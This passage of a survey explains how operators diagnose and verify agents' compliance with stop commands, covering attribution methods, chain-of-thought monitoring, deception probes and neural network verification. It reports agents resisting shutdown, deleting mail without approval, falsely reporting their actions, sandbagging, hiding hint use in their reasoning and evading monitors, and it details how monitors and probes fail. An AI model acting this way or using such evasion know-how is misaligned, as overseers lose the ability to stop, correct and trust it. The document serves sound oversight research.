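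Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did a variant of it. Guided backpropagation's maps of a bird stayed the same even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, because the bird's outline remained through much of the randomisation but the pattern of positive and negative credit broke down almost immediately.

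*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of these checks depends partly on the task. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. This weakens the ranking of methods but not the warning against judging a map by eye. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake an integrated-gradients map for a legitimate explanation even when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

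### What attributions cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that cases like the two-agent example exist for any model class as flexible as ordinary neural networks. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the credit it would get on its own.

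Suppose someone uses such a method to decide whether a model responds to small changes in an input. Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising a model that does respond, and specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising one that doesn't. By the theorem, specificity can't exceed 1 minus sensitivity, so in the worst case the method is no better than a coin flip. If a user has at least an 80% chance of catching any responsive model, the worst-case chance of a false alarm is also at least 80%.

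The proof relies on the baseline. Choose any behaviour near the input of interest, then reshape the model far away from it until the credit equals any number you like. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways around the input and still receive the same attribution. (The theorem assumes inputs with a continuous range, or at least many possible values, so agents A and B illustrate it without strictly falling under it.)

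Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether the worst case is common, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images, where each test involved a single pixel.

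Their alternative is to change the input many times and observe the model's output, which is less elegant than an attribution but answers the user's question. In one example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than a known limit.

Correlated inputs cause a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a machine-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on different inputs from a correlated group. A stop signal could easily belong to such a group. If it nearly always arrived at the end of a task during training, it would be hard to tell from the data whether the agent had learned to obey the signal or to notice that it had finished.

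### Agents that act in sequence

Explainable reinforcement learning adapts these methods to agents that learn by trial and error to choose a sequence of actions. For an agent that plays video games, researchers can compute the gradient of its action scores with respect to the screen's pixels, or they can blur a patch or mask a whole object and see how its choice changes. Some networks also have an attention mechanism, whose weights researchers can plot as a map.

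Other adaptations include counterfactual states (altered scenes where the agent would have acted differently) and reward decomposition, which splits the reward an agent expects into meaningful parts. If an agent resists a stop command, reward decomposition might separate the value of finishing the task from the value of obeying the command. Some researchers instead write the agent's whole policy in a language that people can read.

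Researchers have tested saliency maps more directly than any other adaptation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, and only three of these claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims based on saliency maps by changing the state of the game, which is a better test than altering pixels because the result is still a scene the game could produce.

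The best-known claim concerns Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlights the area around it, so people concluded that the agents had learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighted area didn't reliably move with it, and the strength of the highlighting depended on where the tunnel was.

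In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the agent's own character. When the researchers altered the score in four ways, the agent's performance fell by differing amounts, but the score's brightness followed almost the same course as before. The map had correctly highlighted the score as something that mattered, but nobody could have used it to predict what would happen when the score changed. The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, but moving enemies closer barely changed their brightness.

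These were small networks playing two old games, so the exact results are weak evidence about current systems, but the method transfers more easily. An operator who sees a stop signal highlighted on a map should remove it, move it or send it at a different time, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected from the map.

### Explaining language-model agents

Attribution is harder for a language-model agent because its input is long and its output is partly random. *AgentSHAP* (2025) reduces the first problem by attributing the agent's response to its tools instead of to individual words. It samples orders of the tools to avoid computation that grows exponentially with their number. This could show that the tool for deleting mail mattered to what Yue's agent did, but not why the agent used it without approval.

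Randomness in a language model's answers undermines the guarantees of Shapley values. These values compare the output with and without an input, but the model may answer the same prompt differently twice, so some of the difference may be chance. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) found that the guarantees hold for some ways of computing the values but not for others, and that users have to trade them off against speed.

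The larger difficulty is that an agent's failure often develops over many steps. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that handled airline customer service. Another language model read the log of each run, without being told the outcome, and marked violations such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the current state. Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The sample was small, and the pattern didn't hold in a second test, on web tasks, where the agent succeeded too rarely for a fair comparison.

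Chaduvula and colleagues then trained a simple model to predict success from these violations and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the violations sensibly on average but couldn't locate the step at which a particular run went wrong. SHAP was applied to the simple model and not to the agent's own decisions, so this isn't quite a test of attribution on agents. Still, an operator investigating a failed stop needs to find that step and would naturally look for it in the log.

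Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, build the explanation from the agent's log. Their system splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent treats a requirement as settled in its next action, and whether the log contains evidence that it is. A language model proposes these entries with pointers to the log. Ordinary code then rejects unsupported entries and labels any mismatch between the agent's action and the evidence.

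In Yue's case, one requirement would have been her approval. The agent deleted mail as if it had approval, but the log contained none, so the system should have flagged a mismatch at the first deletion. In tests on two benchmarks, people and automated judges rated the system's explanations as more faithful and more complete than those from a language model that was simply asked to explain the log. The system's explanations still describe only behaviour. A missing approval doesn't show whether the model had lost the rule or disregarded it. To find out, someone would have to check whether the rule was still in the model's context. Reading the model's chain of thought or its internal activations might also help, but both raise their own faithfulness problems.

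### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early user study with a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

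In another experiment, people recruited online compared explanations from two text classifiers and usually picked the one that was more accurate on new websites (69% against 57%), even though the other had scored higher on the original test data. Others with no expertise in machine learning improved the classifier that did worse on new websites by crossing out words that seemed irrelevant. They did this over three rounds, spending an average of 3.6 minutes each per round.

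These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Anybody could recognise the faults once an explanation pointed to them, and the students answered the same questions a second time, with no comparison group. Neither experiment measured over-trust, which would require showing people a plausible explanation of a bad decision.

There are reasons to expect over-trust. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations and other automated advice, which is desirable only if the advice is good. They also describe an image classifier that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they thought this would increase trust in the classifier because it showed that the mistake was reasonable. But an unfaithful explanation can look just as reasonable, and even the experts who made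 the 46 claims about game-playing agents rarely checked them.

### From an explanation to a test

A local explanation can give someone investigating a failed stop a possible diagnosis and a way to test it. If an explanation suggests that agent B would have carried on with an unfinished task, the operator can send B a stop signal halfway through a task and see whether it continues. If it does, that single run confirms the fault and the condition that triggers it. Google DeepMind's researchers used Gemini's written reasoning in much the same way.

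If B stops, the operator learns only about that run. Further explanations don't add up to a guarantee, because each describes the model around one input, and the next stop command may arrive during a task that nobody has tried. The exception is an abductive explanation such as "the signal alone suffices", which covers every state of the task because computing it means proving that no state would change the decision. The proof for agent A requires checking two rows of a table, but an agent controlled by a large neural network has far too many possible situations to list, so the proof needs other methods.

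## Reading an agent's reasoning and internal states

Investigators can also examine what a language-model agent writes and computes between receiving an input and acting. Many agents run on reasoning models, which developers train to write a chain of thought while working towards an answer or action. The model's activations are the numbers its network computes in each layer for every token. Both exist before the agent acts, so a monitor that could interpret them might raise an alarm before the agent disabled a shutdown mechanism, while a log would record this only afterwards. But the chain of thought can omit considerations that affected the action, and researchers can interpret only a small part of the activations.

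### What a monitor can find in a chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads an agent's chain of thought and other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the agent's action, replace it with a safer one or have someone review it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this might work.

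Models need to write out their reasoning for hard tasks. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information about each token passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. Any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text, which people can usually follow because models learn to write from human language.

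The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's sabotage" before committing sabotage. Google DeepMind's researchers read what Gemini wrote after the shutdown notice and concluded that it resisted shutdown because its instructions conflicted.

The first reason helps little with a simple stop command. An agent can ignore one by making its next tool call, which takes hardly any reasoning. To detect this, a monitor has to rely on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, which Korbak and colleagues consider less robust. The first reason applies better to elaborate resistance, such as secretly copying the model's weights to another server.

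### Whether the text is faithful

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a chain of thought is faithful to what caused the output. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers that answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

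Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on two reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily an honest one. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This matters for shutdown because one suspected cause of resistance is that training rewards models for getting past obstacles. Models may not mention a habit learned this way in their reasoning.

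Young gave six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. When Summer Yue asked her agent why it had deleted her mail, she had only its reply, which by this measure is less likely than its chain of thought to acknowledge what influenced it.

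These percentages are less precise than they appear. Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways and got faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to consider an answer it had overlooked, and the model might then choose that answer because of the arguments it writes down. That seems a fair defence of the model's honesty, but it is less reassuring to an operator who needs to know that a stray sentence in the input changed what the agent did.

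### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect a property of a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. This is less demanding than faithfulness, because the chain of thought can omit most of the causes of the behaviour and still contain the one sentence the monitor needs.

OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests in 2025. In each test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes three types:

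- In an intervention test, researchers change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

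OpenAI scores the monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (the share of real cases it catches) by its true negative rate (the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone). *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calls this score g-mean². A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores zero. The one that flags nothing would still have high accuracy, because misbehaviour is rare.

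These tests take some work to build. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier check, in which any capable language model rates a chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning that leads to the answer). Developers can use these ratings to notice a decline in either, but a chain of thought that is legible and looks complete can still be unfaithful.

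### Why training on the chain of thought may spoil it

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final result, so it doesn't specifically reward a reasoning model for making its chain of thought look innocent. Korbak and colleagues therefore think the text may reveal intentions that the model's answers don't.

Suppose a developer finds an agent writing about how to get round a shutdown and adds a penalty for such text. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up the behaviour or by no longer writing about it, and if it carries on silently, it also keeps any reward it was getting for finishing the task. Training could therefore remove the text that alerted the developer without changing the behaviour.

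The pressure can also be indirect. The same network writes the chain of thought and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. Over many training runs, even using a monitor to find and fix flaws in the training tasks may favour models whose flaws the monitor misses. Supervising the reasoning might also teach models to reason more safely, so Korbak and colleagues don't call for a ban on it. They recommend that developers measure monitorability during training and, if it falls, consider going back to an earlier version of the model.

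New designs could cause the same loss without such training if they let a model do long reasoning in its activations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used a design called a looped Transformer in GPT-6 Astra. Several safety experts were alarmed, mostly because they feared other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. But unusual designs don't always have this effect. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied OpenAI's tests to a model that generates text by diffusion and found it about as monitorable as its ordinary counterpart.

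### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly empty, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it persisted in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In the health test, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave an apparently unrelated reason, which is the kind of failure hint tests are designed to detect.

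Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, although OpenAI thinks part of that gain is an artefact of the tests. Monitors that also saw the chain of thought generally did worse than they had with Sol.

OpenAI also measured how well its models can control their own chains of thought by instructing them, for example, to reason only in lowercase letters. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model that can shape this text on request may also be able to hide things in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, but almost never against a specialised monitor that could see everything it did.

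OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. It concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. But Astra can do many more of these tasks than earlier models could, and ignoring a stop command is presumably one of them.

OpenAI hasn't fully explained the decline. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that Astra's design didn't cause the increase in control. If so, monitorability can decline even when developers follow the advice not to train on the chain of thought.

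OpenAI released Astra because most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks set by OpenAI staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. A monitor that misses more misbehaviour also flags less, so a model's good record is harder to interpret when the model has become harder to monitor. Missed misbehaviour probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many of the serious cases, such as deleting data without approval, are visible in the model's actions.

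### Probes on activations

Activations don't depend on what a model chooses to write. At each layer and token, the network holds a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a vector, h. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns this vector into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ maps their sum to a value between 0 and 1. To build a deception probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive examples, run them through the model, and fit w and b so that p is high for the deceptive ones. The probe raises an alarm whenever p exceeds a chosen threshold. It takes very little computation to run because the network has already computed h.

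Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) reported in *Caught in the Act* that their probes could tell deceptive arguments from honest ones with more than 90% accuracy in some small open models. The probes did no better than chance in the early layers and were most accurate in the middle ones.

Agents are a harder case. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressure, such as a message from an apparent authority or a corrupted file. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. One agent told the user it had deleted all the eligible emails when it had deleted none. The researchers ran the transcripts through a separate open model and trained probes on that model's activations, so the probes measured that model's internal states, not the agents'.

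The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, so it scored a randomly chosen deceptive run above a randomly chosen honest one about 98% of the time. The number of deceptive runs it caught depended on how many false alarms the researchers would accept.

| False alarms per harmless turn | Runs with false claims caught | Runs with any deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
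| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

Only 37 runs contained false claims, so these rates are rough. The false-alarm rates are per turn, and the benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, even the strictest threshold would raise a false alarm in about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs.

Probes also detect lies less reliably when the lies differ from those they were trained on. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, first tested detectors on models that had been told to lie. Two activation probes and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something, such as deliberately doing badly at maths, and the same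 detectors scored only 0.50 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose chains of thought revealed what they were hiding. The researchers also found a calibration error in an earlier deception probe. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

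One reason for such failures is that a probe may learn something that merely accompanied lying in its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight earlier probes through tests in which the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted the beliefs of a character the model was playing, or broke a formatting instruction. Each probe failed at least one test, and many tracked likelihood or obedience to instructions instead of truth. A probe for shutdown resistance could easily fail in the same way. If every resistant example came from an agent with an unfinished task, the probe might learn to detect unfinished tasks instead of resistance.

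### Features, circuits and causal tests

Even an accurate probe shows only that a model's activations contain some information, not that the model uses it to decide what to do.

To study this, researchers try to break activations down into meaningful parts. A common approach treats h as a sum of features, each a fixed direction in the space of activations that ideally corresponds to one concept:

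h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + ... + aₙfₙ

The f terms are the directions, and the a terms measure how active each one is. The features are called sparse because almost all of the a terms are zero at any given moment, so a person has only a short list of active features to inspect. A circuit is a group of features that are connected through the network's weights and together perform a step of a computation. In a hypothetical circuit, a feature for "the user said stop" activates one for "end the run", unless a feature for "task unfinished" suppresses the "end the run" feature.

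That account would be only a hypothesis until someone tested it by intervening on the network. Researchers can remove a feature from the activations and let the network continue (ablation), or replace part of the activations with values from elsewhere, such as another run (patching). If ablating "task unfinished" made the agent stop on command, that would be good evidence that the feature had been keeping it going. Knowing how a network works internally can also help shorten mathematical proofs about it.

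The most relevant recent work is by Anthropic. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write. It measures how a small change to the activations in layer ℓ would, on average, change the final layer's activations at the same and later tokens:

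J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average covers many positions in 1,000 different texts, which filters out effects specific to one context. Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", though neither appeared in the prompt or the output.

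Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the parts of the activations that the lens identifies, and compare it to the "global workspace" that the brain has, according to one theory of consciousness. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Their causal tests support the narrower claim that models use this space for deliberate reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, when researchers kept Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

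In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model recognised the test. Ablating these representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour, and this is the most useful finding for shutdown tests. Developers usually look for test awareness in the chain of thought. OpenAI found it there in 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding runs and 2.8% of Sol's. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in 50.6% of its samples when Astra was reasoning at maximum effort. Reading the text can't show how a model would have behaved if it had believed the situation was real. Ablation would at least let researchers compare a model's behaviour in a shutdown test with and without its recognition of the test.

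The lens's inventors acknowledge that it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, that its readings in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and that it captures the model's workspace only approximately. A missing word is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept.

### What to do with an alarm

An obvious use for a monitor is to connect it to a kill switch, so that an alarm shuts the agent down automatically. Whether this is sensible depends on how rare resistance is. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that 1 episode in 10,000 is resistant, and that a monitor catches 95% of resistant episodes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Over a million episodes, it would give these results:

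| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 100 | 95 |
| Not resistant | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 0.9%. An automatic shutdown would stop about 105 well-behaved agents for every resistant one, some in the middle of jobs where an abrupt stop does harm. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless episode in 10,500. The probes in Zhang and colleagues' study wrongly flag far more than that.

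The illustration seems plausible given OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's simulated coding tasks for serious misbehaviour of any kind, not just resistance to shutdown. The most severe category, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, has been triggered only by mistake or in artificial tests. When OpenAI uses Astra internally, the monitoring system alerts people, who can then stop the work.

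A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if acting on an alarm takes little time or compute. Korbak and colleagues give the example of having the model generate another response. A harness could also pause the agent and run a second monitor. If both monitors had the same error rates and made mistakes independently, nearly half of the alarms that both raised would be correct. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought would probably share many mistakes, so it would be better to pair one that reads the text with one that examines actions or activations.

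Alarms are also more reliable once someone has sent a stop command. If 10% of agents resisted at that point, about 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. But the operator would hardly need the monitor by then, because a simple timer could trigger an external cutoff if the agent was still running. A monitor is most useful before any command, when it might catch an agent tampering with the shutdown mechanism, but that is also when resistance is rarest and false alarms are the biggest problem.

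The error rates are only empirical guarantees and may change after testing. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates to a model can shift a probe's false-positive rate while its AUROC barely changes. If the example's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 2%, the share of correct alarms would fall by half, and a developer who checked only the AUROC might not notice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform worse on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which are normal for an agent.

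An alarm can justify pausing an agent and having someone investigate, and the agent's chain of thought or activations may help that person work out what went wrong. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a model can do harm without writing any suspicious reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that significant advances are needed before developers can base a robust argument for a system's safety on chain-of-thought monitoring.

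## Proving that a neural network halts on command

A neural network's inputs are usually numbers that can take any value in a range, so even a million tests would leave untested values between them. A neural network verifier instead checks a whole region of inputs at once. This works for small networks that take only a few numbers as input, including some designed to keep aircraft from colliding. It is nowhere near able to prove that a language model will stop when told to.

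### A network small enough to verify by hand

Suppose a network reads an observation x and a stop flag s, which is 1 if someone has sent a stop command and 0 otherwise. It gives each available action a score, and the harness carries out the action with the highest one. A specification for halting on command could then be:

For every x in the region R, if s = 1, then score(halt) > score(a) for every other action a.

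A verifier looks for a counterexample, which here is an observation in R where the flag is on and some other action scores at least as high as halting. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it can prove or disprove every claim given enough time.

Take a network with only two actions, and let R be every x from 0 to 1:

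continue = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x)
halt = 1.6s

ReLU(z), short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and changes a negative one to 0. In this region both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so the continue score is 2x − x = x, which is at most 1. The halt score is 1.6, so the claim is true. Nobody can simplify a network with thousands of ReLUs by hand, so verifiers use mechanical methods.

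The method that needs the least computation is to carry a lowest and a highest possible value through each operation (interval bounds). ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so the continue score is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is above 1.6, so the proof fails even though the claim is true. The bound is too loose because it combines the value of ReLU(2x) at x = 1 with the value of ReLU(x) at x = 0, although x must be the same in both terms.

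Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. For x from 0 to 0.5, the continue score is at most 1 − 0 = 1. For x from 0.5 to 1, it is at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Both are below 1.6, which proves the claim. In general, the interval bound for x between a and b is 2b − a, and the true maximum is b, so the error equals the width of the region and halves each time the region is halved.

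| Range of x | Interval bound on the continue score | True maximum | Result, with a halt score of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | Undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Proved |
| 0 to 2 | 4 | 2 | False, for example at x = 1.8 |

No amount of splitting will help in the last row, because above x = 1.6 the network scores continuing higher than stopping even when the stop flag is on.

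Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it tracks how each quantity depends on x. On the original region, it shows that the continue score equals x, without any splitting. It has to approximate only when a ReLU's input could have either sign. If x could range from −1 to 1, for example, the method would bound each ReLU above and below by straight lines. ReLU(2x) is at most x + 1, and ReLU(x) is at least αx for any slope α from 0 to 1, so the continue score is at most x + 1 − αx. With α = 0 this bound reaches 2 and the proof fails again, but with α = 1 the bound is 1. The choice of slopes can therefore determine whether a proof succeeds.

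An exact solver splits each ReLU into two cases, one where it passes its input through and one where it outputs 0. Once every ReLU has a case, the network is linear, and linear programming can decide whether a counterexample exists. For x from −1 to 1, the two ReLUs have four combinations of cases, but two are impossible because they require x to be both positive and negative. In the other two, the continue score is x or 0, so it can't reach 1.6. This method becomes difficult for larger networks because n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations.

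### From Reluplex to alpha-beta-CROWN

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that a solver can skip most of those combinations. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. It starts with trial values for every quantity in the network, some of which may violate the constraints, for example when a ReLU's output doesn't match its input. It then repairs the mismatches one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on each quantity, which often shows that a ReLU can only be in one case. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

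Reluplex was tested on 45 networks developed as an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB, while the lookup table they were meant to replace needs over 2 GB. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU can be active or inactive, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

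Two of the ten properties closely resemble halting on command. They require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. A property about distant, slower aircraft was harder to prove. Reluplex succeeded for 41 of 45 networks, at an average of 2.7 hours per proof, and timed out on the other four. It also found an input where one network's advice conflicted with the lookup table, a fault the developers planned to fix by retraining.

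One of the failures was due to a faulty specification, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This property failed in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Specifications for halting are likely to have similar faults.

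In 2019 some of the same researchers released Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that handles more kinds of network. They used it to check the first four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, includes the same checks plus the six single-network properties, for a total of 186. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check. Faster hardware and better algorithms have both contributed to the improvement since 2017.

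The winner in both 2025 and 2026 was alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The "alpha" refers to slopes like the one in the example above, which the tool tunes automatically. The "beta" refers to a way of building each split into the bounds, so the tool doesn't need a full linear program for every case. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the tool's developers reported that a further technique, which discards parts of the region already proved safe, cut the running time by over half on one type of control problem.

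Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track in 2026, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The results varied a good deal by type of problem:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advisories | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for reworded sentences | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
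| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after pixel changes | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after very small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The 94% success rate applies to the competition's benchmarks, not to neural networks in general. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and the organisers would like to see less tuning of tools to them. Some of the problems are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without any splitting, settled 46% of them. But several benchmarks leave out the easiest cases on purpose. Another, on image classifiers trained to be verifiable, keeps some easy cases but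 draws 36 of its 60 problems from those that alpha-beta-CROWN had earlier failed to settle or taken more than 100 seconds to settle. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled only 38 of the 60.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is almost 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet the tool settled every VGG-16 problem. Some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's ReLUs presumably stayed in the same case throughout the region. Transformers are harder to verify for their size because attention uses more complicated functions than ReLU, and straight lines enclose these functions less tightly.

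### What NP-completeness rules out

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if someone can check a proposed solution quickly, which here means running the network on the supposed counterexample. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all.

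The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a neural network. In 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" and must decide whether some choice of true and false makes all of them true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute a clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

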